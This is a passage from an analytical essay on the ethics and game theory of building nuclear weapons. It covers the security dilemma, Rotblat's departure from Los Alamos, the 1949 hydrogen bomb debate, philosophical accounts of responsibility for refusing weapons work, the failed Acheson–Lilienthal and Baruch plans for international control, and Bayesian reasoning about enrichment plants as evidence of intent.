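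Even in the first table, much depends on the 0. If it is changed to −10, refraining makes sense only when the rival is more than 92 per cent likely to refrain too. With −100, the figure is 99 per cent. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind arms races, and cites the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Supporters thought catastrophe almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, while opponents thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety. A country with such a margin can wait to see what its rival does. Frisch and Peierls believed that Britain had none, because a bomb would take months to make and no defence would work in the meantime.

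The result also depends on the value of both sides building. Suppose that value is −1 in the second table instead of 2, because two hostile nuclear powers would probably end up at war. Refraining is still worth 4q, but building is now worth 5q − (1 − q), or 6q − 1. Refraining is better when q is below one half, meaning that the rival will probably build. In this game, called Chicken, an adversary's determination to build is a reason to hold back, so each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down. The competition argument therefore holds only if facing an armed rival unarmed is worse than both sides having the weapon, an assumption its supporters seldom defend.

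Governments sometimes overlook one of the possible outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote it, considered what would happen if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off, but if only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off, so Nicholson favoured building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. By his own reasoning, that would have left Britain exactly as secure as if both had built, and saved it the cost of a railway.

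Rivals can also misjudge each other's payoffs. To study this in the American and Soviet arms race, the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed the U.S. Senate and, because Soviet leaders were out of reach, people standing in for the Soviet elite (*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, 1985). For *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), he asked members of the Australian and Israeli parliaments to estimate what leaders on both sides wanted. He concluded that by then each superpower liked mutual reductions best but thought the other would most like to arm alone. Each put itself in the first table and its rival in the second. A government that believes this expects no restraint from its rival, so it builds, which seems to confirm the rival's equally mistaken belief.

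The evidence about Soviet preferences is indirect, and politicians have reason to tell a researcher that they favour disarmament. Plous accepts that preferences on both sides resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War. Still, if Plous is right about the later years, the two governments kept arming because they misunderstood each other's aims, and a clear series of limited disarmament steps might have corrected the mistake.

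### The security dilemma

In practice a rival watches what its opponent builds and responds, which the discussion so far has left out. Jervis calls the resulting problem the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. But when Britain kept a navy large enough to protect its shipping, the same ships could raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the British intended.

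Suppose two governments have the payoffs in the first table, and each thinks it 70 per cent likely that the other will refrain. Both estimates are above the threshold of two thirds, so neither government builds. Then a false report lowers one government's estimate to 60 per cent, and that government starts a programme as a precaution. The other sees the programme and starts its own, because building now gets it 2 and refraining gets it 0. Each ends up with 2 instead of 4, and the government that moved first can cite its rival's programme as proof that it was right to build.

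The builder could explain that its programme is only a precaution, but its rival has little reason to rely on that. Jervis points out that even a sincere government cannot bind its successors. A government that uses both the competition argument and the intent argument is asking others to disregard its own capability while it treats theirs as a reason to arm. The two arguments do not strictly contradict each other, since a government can accept that a rival's enrichment plant does not prove a plan to build bombs and still think the risk too great to ignore. But the rival can reason in the same way. With the payoffs in the first table, a rival that is 60 per cent sure of the builder's good intentions will arm anyway.

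Leaders who overlook this tend to make things worse. In a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing "when no man pursueth". Jervis uses the exchange to illustrate a common error. Leaders who assume everyone knows their aims are peaceful take any objection as a sign of aggression, and then see more reason to arm.

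The opposite error can do just as much harm. Jervis argues that British leaders in the 1930s so feared provoking an unnecessary conflict that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances that they could satisfy. By March 1940 Britain was already at war with Germany, so a bomb project could hardly damage relations between them. The security dilemma was therefore a much weaker objection to Frisch and Peierls's argument than it would be to the same argument made by a government in peacetime.

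According to Jervis, the security dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking, and almost disappears when defensive weapons are easy to tell apart from offensive ones. A fixed fort, for example, protects a country without threatening its neighbours much. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and nobody can tell the two kinds of weapon apart, a situation Jervis thinks Europe resembled before 1914.

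There is no effective defence against nuclear weapons, but Jervis argues that deterrence can have the same calming effect as a defence would. If both sides have enough weapons that would survive an attack, neither gains by striking first, and neither has to match everything the other builds. This supports the idea of a counter-threat, but only if the weapons can survive an attack, a condition that Frisch and Peierls did not discuss. If two countries each had only a few bombs at a known airfield, both would be tempted to strike first, and the outcome in which both build might be worth much less than 2.

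Enrichment plants do badly on Jervis's other test, whether states can tell offensive from defensive capabilities, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. A country that builds a plant only for electricity can therefore alarm its neighbours almost as much as a country that wants a bomb, unless inspectors can show that the plant is making only reactor fuel.

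## The argument for refusing to build

Some people accept that a rival may build a terrible weapon and still refuse to help build one themselves. Pacifists refuse to work on any weapon, but many refusals are narrower. A scientist may work on a bomb to deter one enemy and stop once that enemy is no longer a threat, or may accept one kind of bomb and reject a much larger one. The early history of nuclear weapons has a well-known example of each.

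### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Britain, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb. He did so for the reason Frisch and Peierls had given, to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own. In a 1985 article quoted by the blogger Bruce Miller (2005), he recalled that he had never imagined the Allies would use theirs, even against Germany.

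In *Rotblat Account*, a longer extract from the article, Rotblat describes how he lost this reason for staying. In March 1944, over dinner at the Los Alamos laboratory, General Leslie Groves said that the real purpose of the project he ran was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany. He could also see that, with the Americans taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. According to the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he kept working because the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and on Christmas Eve he sailed for Britain.

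Rotblat left the project because the competition argument's second premise, that the rival will build the weapon, had turned out to be false, not because he rejected the argument itself. Anyone else who had joined for the same reason could have drawn the same conclusion, yet Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds.

The most common reason colleagues gave Rotblat for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work. These are one man's impressions after forty years, but they point to a weakness in the competition argument. People who start a project because of a rival find other reasons to keep going,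 so the work may continue after the danger that justified it has passed.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. It could hardly influence his colleagues, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The cover story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He went into medical physics and later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. Even so, he wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

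### The hydrogen bomb decision

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and politicians called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to make that effort.

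The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more would make the explosion bigger, limited only by the size of bomb that an aircraft or ship could carry. The committee knew of no non-military use for the Super, so nobody could defend it by pointing to peaceful benefits, as people do with enrichment plants.

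All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about whether their refusal should depend on what the Soviet Union did. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote in a majority annex that "a super bomb should never be produced". They argued that using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage. They also thought that American work on the Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one. Even if only the Soviets had the weapon, they argued, it would not be disastrous, because the large American stock of atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reprisal.

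Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that Oppenheimer agreed at his 1954 security hearing that the majority annex had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash programme.

The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to declare that starting to develop it would be wrong, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. They thought the United States would probably detect preparations that had reached the point of a test, even without inspectors. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reads this as a conditional refusal, which implied that America would need the Super if the Soviet Union built one. But Fermi and Rabi never explained why America would need it, and they too thought atomic bombs were adequate for retaliation.

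In the same report, the committee asked for more atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, so it was not against nuclear weapons in general. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, told President Truman that he saw no moral difference between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. His objection exposes a tension in the majority's case, because if atomic bombs could do comparable damage in a reprisal, giving up the Super might not spare many civilians.

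Lee DuBridge, a physicist who had signed the majority annex, replied to arguments of this kind in December. He calculated that a bomb with 1,000 times the energy would destroy only 100 times the area, because the area grows as the two-thirds power of the energy. About thirty atomic bombs could probably do as much damage to any realistic target as one Super, and each Super would use material and reactor time that could have made eight atomic bombs, so the military gain was modest. DuBridge also saw no need to draw a sharp moral line between the two weapons. He argued that a great step towards weapons of mass destruction would worsen the United States' moral position, whatever it already was.

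Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, thought it more dangerous to hold back than to build. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the United States "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy". He believed the Soviet Union could build the Super and, as "a government of atheists", was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. If America renounced the weapon, the Soviets might be the only ones to have it. He also doubted that the Kremlin would believe a renunciation and warned that reversing it in a crisis might look like a statement of hostile intent.

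Strauss put the argument to a fellow commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, as three written questions. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could build the Super and that they might. He wrote that he didn't know whether America could then afford to be without it, and asked in return whether America could afford "the international situation for which we are in part responsible". Strauss labelled the page "Oversimplification". But Smyth had noticed that an American programme would itself affect the rivalry, which Strauss's questions left out.

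Edward Teller, the physicist who had supported the Super most consistently, warned that America's situation would be "hopeless" if the Soviets demonstrated one first. In 1945 he had told Fermi that if the bomb was possible, scientists could only delay it by some years. After Truman's decision he also argued that scientists should find out how the laws of nature work and leave the decision to build the bomb to the American people and their elected representatives. Teller was right that eight advisers had no authority to decide for the country, but the people had little chance to decide either, because Truman had forbidden officials and advising scientists to discuss the subject in public.

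Truman approved the project on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whose advice he trusted, had asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm "by example". In March, after learning that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union, Truman secretly ordered preparations for mass production, before anyone knew whether the Super would work. The weapon did work, and an American test in March 1954 was 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and more than twice as powerful as expected, according to a caption in the reprint of *1950* (1950), an article by Bethe, a physicist who opposed the weapon.

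Teller wrote in 1998 that he was not sorry for having invented the hydrogen bomb, according to Physics World's *Teller has no regrets over bomb* (1998). York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* concluded that the committee that advised against building it had been basically correct, though any such judgment depends partly on how the Soviet Union would have responded to American restraint.

### Responsibility for what one foresees

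Teller's division of labour would make scientists responsible for little beyond their calculations. The philosopher John Forge argues against this in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's book. On what he calls the standard view, people are responsible only for what they intend. A physicist who studies reprocessing to make reactor fuel would then bear no responsibility if a government used the method to make bombs. Forge objects that we commonly also hold people responsible for what they foresee, and sometimes for what they should have foreseen. A railway guard who fails to check that the doors are closed is to blame for any harm that follows, whereas a passenger who overlooked them would not be. Forge argues that scientists have a role like the guard's because their work affects so many people.

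Responsibility for a foreseen harm does not automatically make the work wrong. Forge asks the physicist to justify the project as if the bomb were its main purpose, and then to offer the peaceful use as a reason not to abandon it. The peaceful use counts only if it prevents harm, so disposing of dangerous waste would help the physicist's case, but a merely convenient product would not. This test is stricter than the doctrine of double effect, because not intending the bomb does not count in the physicist's favor.

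Weapons research is usually justified as defence. Forge would ask whether the weapon is necessary, whether others will acquire it and use it for evil, and what the alternatives are. He thinks that in practice the answers never justify the work. His conclusion depends on ranking not harming people above preventing harm. He treats the first as a rule that anyone must justify breaking, and the second as only an ideal that morality encourages. Someone who ranked the two equally could argue that British physicists in 1940 had a duty to build a bomb that might prevent a German attack. Forge replies that it would have been better if nobody had ever tried to make one. That may be true, but the British physicists could only decide whether to try themselves.

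### George and the keener chemist

Sometimes a refusal seems to make matters worse. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George declines, the post will go to another chemist, who has no scruples about the work and will pursue it with more zeal.

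If only outcomes matter, George should accept, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams thought this answer wrong because it assumes that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. George would then be as responsible for the other chemist's zealous research as for his own. Williams held that each person has a special responsibility for his own actions. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life. Demanding that he drop it whenever someone else's plans change the calculation attacks his integrity, by which Williams meant the connection between a person's convictions and what he does.

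A critic could call this self-indulgent, since George's integrity does not help the people whom faster research might kill. Williams did not think integrity outweighed everything. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one himself, and Williams thought that he probably should. Jim's choice will immediately decide whether the captives in front of him live. George can only predict how another man would do the job, and it is much less clear whether taking it himself would save anyone.

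### When someone else really will do it

Jonathan Glover, another philosopher, had more sympathy with the excuse that "if I don't, someone else will". In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he judged actions by their consequences, so he accepted that a refusal achieves nothing if a replacement would produce exactly the same results and there are no side effects. But he thought those conditions were met less often than people claim.

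The excuse depends on how likely George is to be replaced and how much harm the replacement would do. Suppose George would do 2 units of harm in the post, and the laboratory would find a replacement with probability r if he declined. If the replacement would also do 2 units, declining leads to an expected harm of 2r, which is never more than 2. The prospect of an equally harmful replacement therefore doesn't give George a harm-based reason to take the post. At most, it shows that taking it would do no extra harm. If the replacement is keener and would do 3 units, accepting reduces the expected harm only if 3r is greater than 2, so r must exceed two thirds.

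Physicists who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb were hard to replace because few people had their ability. In March 1950 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained that the lack of enthusiasm among Oppenheimer, Bethe and others was making it harder to recruit theorists. He listed Richard Feynman as "pretty definitely 'no'", and Julian Schwinger would not come as things stood. Both later won Nobel Prizes. The refusals did not stop the bomb, and after war broke out in Korea that June, Bethe and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to help.

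The excuse also leaves out the effect one person's refusal can have on others. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the Super. Nine days later he signed the majority annex, and he later gave Conant's firm opposition as a reason for changing his mind. Galison and Bernstein also report that Bethe decided to stay out after a long talk with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. Rotblat could not influence others this way when he left Los Alamos, because he had to keep his reasons secret.

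### True of each person, false of all together

Suppose a weapons laboratory needs ten chemists and only twelve in the country are qualified. If the other eleven are willing, any one chemist can truthfully say that his refusal would change nothing. But that excuse fails for three chemists who could refuse together, because only nine would remain and the laboratory could not do the work.

In practice a chemist rarely knows what the others will do. If each of the other eleven has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that exactly two refuse is 55 × 0.2² × 0.8⁹, or about 30 per cent. In that case his own refusal would stop the work. A chemist who assumes that refusing is pointless is ignoring that chance.

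Glover used a story about bandits to argue that it is also a mistake to ignore harms too small to notice. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bowl, each has plainly harmed someone. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, no villager can notice what any single bandit has done, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, however small his effect on each villager.

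Seumas Miller, who also contributed to Rappert and Selgelid's book, gives an account of responsibility that covers both cases. In what he calls a joint action, several people share an end that none of them achieves alone, and each does his part on condition that the others do theirs. If the action or its foreseeable result matters morally, they are jointly responsible for it. For example, when five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies, each is fully responsible for the death, even though no single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. Similarly, a chemist who helps make a weapon cannot escape responsibility by showing that the laboratory would have managed without him.

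Miller does not assign full responsibility to everyone who contributes. A scientist who makes a tiny contribution to a vast project over many years may bear only a small share. Responsibility may also shrink when someone else chooses to misuse the work, and it may disappear if the harm is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's decisions. These limits could excuse many scientists who do dual-use research, but they do much less to excuse the designers of the Super, who knew that it had no use except as a weapon.

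Miller's account also explains why individual conscience may not be enough. A company might want to avoid a dangerous experiment but run it anyway because it expects a less scrupulous competitor to run it. Scientists therefore have a joint responsibility to prevent the harm such experiments could do, and they might meet it through licences for dangerous techniques or limits on certain experiments. Rules that apply to every laboratory remove much of the advantage a less scrupulous one would otherwise gain.

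### Leaving the field to the less scrupulous

The main objection to refusal is that it leaves dangerous work to people with fewer scruples. A blunt version from February 1950, in Mather (1950), held that there was nothing to gain if American scientists decided they were "master politicians" while their Russian counterparts prepared to destroy the country.

Within one country, the objection seems to imply that scientists with doubts should join a project to restrain it. The atomic projects offer little support for this idea. Some of Rotblat's colleagues put off any debate about using the bomb until after the first test, by which time they had already helped to make it. Bethe joined the hydrogen bomb project hoping that the weapon would prove impossible, but it proved feasible. Scrupulous insiders may have more influence elsewhere, but someone who joins for this reason needs a realistic plan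 for using that influence.

The objection is much stronger between countries. Collective refusal can stop a project, which makes it dangerous if only one side's scientists refuse. If every physicist in Britain and America had refused in 1940 and the German project had succeeded, Hitler would have had the only atomic bomb. The General Advisory Committee could reply in 1949 that America already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate, but Frisch and Peierls could not, because Britain had no comparable weapon.

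Refusal is therefore easiest to defend when a country can protect itself without the new weapon. A country that cannot do so needs some assurance that its rival will refuse too, and Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge was an attempt to get it. Truman did not take up their proposal, but he announced that the work would continue "until a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy is achieved" (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

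## The argument for building only under international control

When Truman made that announcement in 1950, people had been proposing international control for six years. They wanted to keep reactors, medical isotopes and research, but they thought no government could safely rely on its rivals' promises. So they proposed letting every country pursue the safe uses of atomic energy and giving the dangerous work to a body that all countries owned jointly.

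### Bohr's appeals and the Franck Report

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned in England how far the bomb project had advanced. According to a 1964 talk by Oppenheimer, reproduced in *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Meade, 2023), Bohr expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He therefore wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin before the bomb was ready and offer him a share in the science and its industrial uses if every country opened its work to the others.

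Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, quotes the memorandum he gave Roosevelt in 1944, in which he argued that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb. Preventing a secret race would require governments to reveal industrial and military work they normally hid. Bohr thought asking for such concessions was also the only way to find out whether other governments were sincere. A government with a secret bomb project has more to lose by admitting foreigners than one without, so a government's response to the request is better evidence of its sincerity than a promise.

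In March 1945 Bohr warned that if the offer came after one side's preparations were far advanced, it might look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept.

Churchill had met Bohr in 1944, and the meeting went badly. Roosevelt was more encouraging, but that September he and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the project to seek an international agreement. Their note of the conversation, in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities, to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Oppenheimer thought they had misunderstood Bohr, who had wanted a private approach to Stalin and no public announcement. Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, but they did not discuss control.

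A month earlier, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory had tried to influence how the world would learn of the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without an international agreement, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration. It said other nations might need three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. The report argued that neither secrecy nor buying up uranium would prevent an arms race, because foreign physicists knew the basic facts and a country as large as the Soviet Union probably had its own uranium. Having more bombs than a rival would not make America safe either, since a rival that feared being outnumbered might attack first.

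The Chicago scientists believed that every great power would want an agreement and that only mistrust stood in the way. They therefore opposed a surprise attack on Japan, which would make it hard to trust America when it later proposed to abolish the weapon. They suggested showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

They also outlined two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that nobody could make bombs, but then nobody could generate much atomic power either. Or it could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium. This would permit power stations, but a country could build up a stock of material, leave the agreement and quickly turn the stock into bombs.

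### Why inspection would not be enough

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then its second-ranking official, to work out what controls the United States should propose. The committee appointed the board of consultants that included Oppenheimer, with David Lilienthal as chairman. The board's report of March 1946 is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

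Barnard and colleagues first considered the obvious scheme, in which countries would run their own mines and plants, promise not to make bombs, and admit inspectors. They unanimously concluded that it would fail. Because peaceful and military work were nearly identical for much of their course, inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant, the type used at Oak Ridge to enrich uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked.

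The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were inspecting, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The board doubted that able scientists would take a job that consisted of looking for bad faith. Host countries would resent foreigners with special privileges questioning their citizens, and each accusation of bribery or obstruction would become a diplomatic quarrel. Mutual suspicion underlay all these problems and would tempt rival countries into secret work.

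### What the international authority would own

The board proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would do the dangerous work itself and license the rest. The board classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 from it, and making the weapon.

| Activity | Who would carry it out | The board's reasoning |
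|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority | Every route to a bomb starts with uranium, and thorium can then add to the supply |
| Enriching uranium | The Authority | Produces bomb material |
| Making and extracting plutonium | The Authority | Produces bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Its staff must know of new dangers first |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Countries and companies, under licence | One reactor's fuel would take two or three years to turn into a few bombs |
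| Small research reactors | Countries and companies, under licence | Too little material to matter |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Anyone | No use in making bombs |

Denatured fuel is bomb material diluted with other isotopes so that it will not readily explode. The board knew that a country could remove the diluting isotopes, but expected this to take complex plants and considerable skill. That protection was weaker than it looked, because enriching uranium for ordinary reactor fuel already takes most of the work needed to enrich it for weapons, and bombs can be made with plutonium from power reactors. The dividing line was therefore safest where the Authority also controlled every plant that could purify the fuel.

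The licensed reactors would also depend on the Authority for fuel. The Authority would make that fuel in dangerous reactors, which would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt the licensed reactors generated. The Authority would therefore run about half of the world's atomic power, and someone would have to decide where to put its plants and how to sell the electricity. The board admitted that these questions were hard and left them to negotiators.

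### How a violation would give warning

Under this plan, the Authority would be the only lawful miner of uranium. An inspector who found a private mine could treat it as a warning without knowing what its owner intended because, as the board put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

A rough calculation suggests that outlawing uranium mining could make a new mine much stronger evidence that a country wants a bomb. Suppose outsiders think a country is 5 per cent likely to want one. If any country may mine uranium, perhaps 90 per cent of those that want a bomb would open a mine, but so would 60 per cent of those that don't. A new mine then raises the estimate only to about 7 per cent. If mining is illegal, perhaps half of the countries that want a bomb would risk it, and only 1 per cent of the others. Finding a mine would then raise the estimate to about 72 per cent.

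Inspectors would still have to find any secret work on a bomb. The board believed nobody could hide the whole effort, from mine to bomb, because it was so large and involved so many unusual steps. But the board conceded that enrichment plants might not always be as huge as those at Oak Ridge.

A government might also seize an international plant on its own soil. The board proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a seizure would alert the others while they had similar facilities of their own to take over. It did not expect United Nations guards to prevent a seizure. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, a country should refrain only if its rival is more than two thirds likely to do the same. If early warning and a plant of its own to take over raised the value of refraining alone from 0 to 1.5, that threshold would fall to one third.

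Spreading the plants would make aggression easier to see but would also leave less time to respond. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, said that another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but that a country that seized a working plant might make one in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch had advised Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt, and Truman trusted him to defend American interests, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In his speech of 14 June 1946, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed keeping the Authority and most of its powers but adding swift penalties, agreed in advance, for offences such as making a bomb or seizing a plant. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto action by the UN Security Council, and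 Baruch insisted that none of them should be able to use that veto to protect a violator.

His reasoning fits the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a penalty cut the value of building alone from 5 to 3, building alone would be worth less than mutual restraint, which is worth 4, and the game would become a Stag Hunt. The countries most able to build a bomb could use a veto to escape the penalty. But abolishing the veto would not have given the United Nations the means to punish a great power without a war. Time's *international faces to the sun* reports that delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic".

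Baruch also set the order of events in America's favour. The board had said only that the United States must stop making bombs at some stage. Baruch said it would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, once the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

### The Soviet answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and negotiate controls afterwards, arguing that talks could not be fair while America could use its monopoly to coerce others. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto.

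At first the Soviet Union said little about checking that countries obeyed the ban. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's files to show how this changed. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

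Each side proposed an order of steps that put the other at risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to let foreign geologists survey its territory while the United States still had bombs and could abandon the plan. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bombs, and Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check for such work.

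At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The vote also shows why Moscow valued its veto, because without one it could expect to lose most votes about its own conduct.

### Why the talks failed

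One explanation is that the American terms were at fault. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review that also covers proposals to revive international control for AI, cites Boudreaux's view that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The board's own statements give this view some support. The board assured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed during the transition. It also recognised that other countries' only security at the time lay in America's peaceful purposes or in secret projects of their own. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to rely on American good intentions during the transition, although the plan was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

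The Americans had their own reasons for caution. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of an official American history, they were rapidly demobilising, saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and would not give up their atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

Another explanation is that Stalin would have refused any terms. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. That alone does not prove he would have refused, since America had a bomb programme too and was offering to end it on conditions. The judgement of Gromyko, who conducted the negotiations, is stronger evidence. Forty years later he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the programme, though he added that Stalin expected Truman to keep his own bombs.

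Espionage also made the American offer less attractive to the Soviet Union. The United States proposed to release its knowledge in stages, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies had already given Soviet scientists some of it. The remaining benefits, such as international plants on Soviet soil, would come late and bring foreign staff. Espionage does not fully explain the Soviet refusal, however, because even with the stolen knowledge the Soviet Union had years of building to do.

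Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, blame a wider range of causes, including, by Hatz's account, excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics. The American terms gave Stalin a good reason to refuse, but the evidence suggests that better terms would probably not have persuaded him in 1946. It is harder to judge whether an approach in 1944 would have persuaded him. Oppenheimer saw nothing in Stalin's behaviour to give "any shred of hope", but he pointed out that Bohr had meant to change the situation in which Stalin would choose.

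### Agreement before trust

The Authority would have made countries that distrusted each other safer once it was operating, but they would have had to trust each other to set it up. The board left the timing of the transition to negotiators and treated it as a separate question from whether the plan would work. Separating the two questions was a mistake, because the negotiators could not agree on who should take the first risk.

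Bohr later argued that the leading country should go first. In 1948 he urged Secretary of State George Marshall to propose full openness between nations, but Marshall did not do so. The risk of a limited first step might have been tolerable, since Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed to start negotiations would shorten a capable rival's five-year effort by at most a year. The Soviet Union would have given up much more by taking a comparable step, because American military officers thought that opening atomic work to inspection would leave no military installation secret.

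After President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal, governments eventually settled for less than international control. Countries kept their own reactors and enrichment plants and accepted international inspection of some of them. Wohlstetter observed in 1967 that people now talked "at most of inspection", although few in 1946 had thought inspection would be enough.

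## What a nuclear programme reveals about a state's intentions

Governments settled for inspection and kept their own enrichment plants, so outsiders still have to judge what each plant is for. How strongly a plant indicates that its owner wants a bomb depends on what a government with peaceful aims would have built instead.

### How strong the evidence is

Let H be the hypothesis that a state wants a bomb, and suppose for now that the only alternative, not-H, is that it wants electricity and nothing else. Let E be the fact that it has an enrichment plant. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis once outsiders know about the plant:

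P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the probability that a state would have such a plant if it wanted a bomb. Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds that a state wants a bomb, given the evidence, are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the state wants a bomb than if it doesn't. Any ratio above 1 raises the probability that the state wants one. The strong form of the intent argument, that a capability is no evidence of intent at all, holds only if the ratio is exactly 1.

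Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state wants a bomb, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that the state has a plant making low-enriched uranium. If 60 per cent of states that want a bomb would have such a plant, and 20 per cent of other states would, the discovery triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. Suppose instead that the state has a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and that half of the states that want a bomb would have one, against 2 per cent of the others. This multiplies the original odds by 25, giving 25 to 9, or about 74 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but the gap between them is realistic, because power stations need low-enriched uranium but not uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

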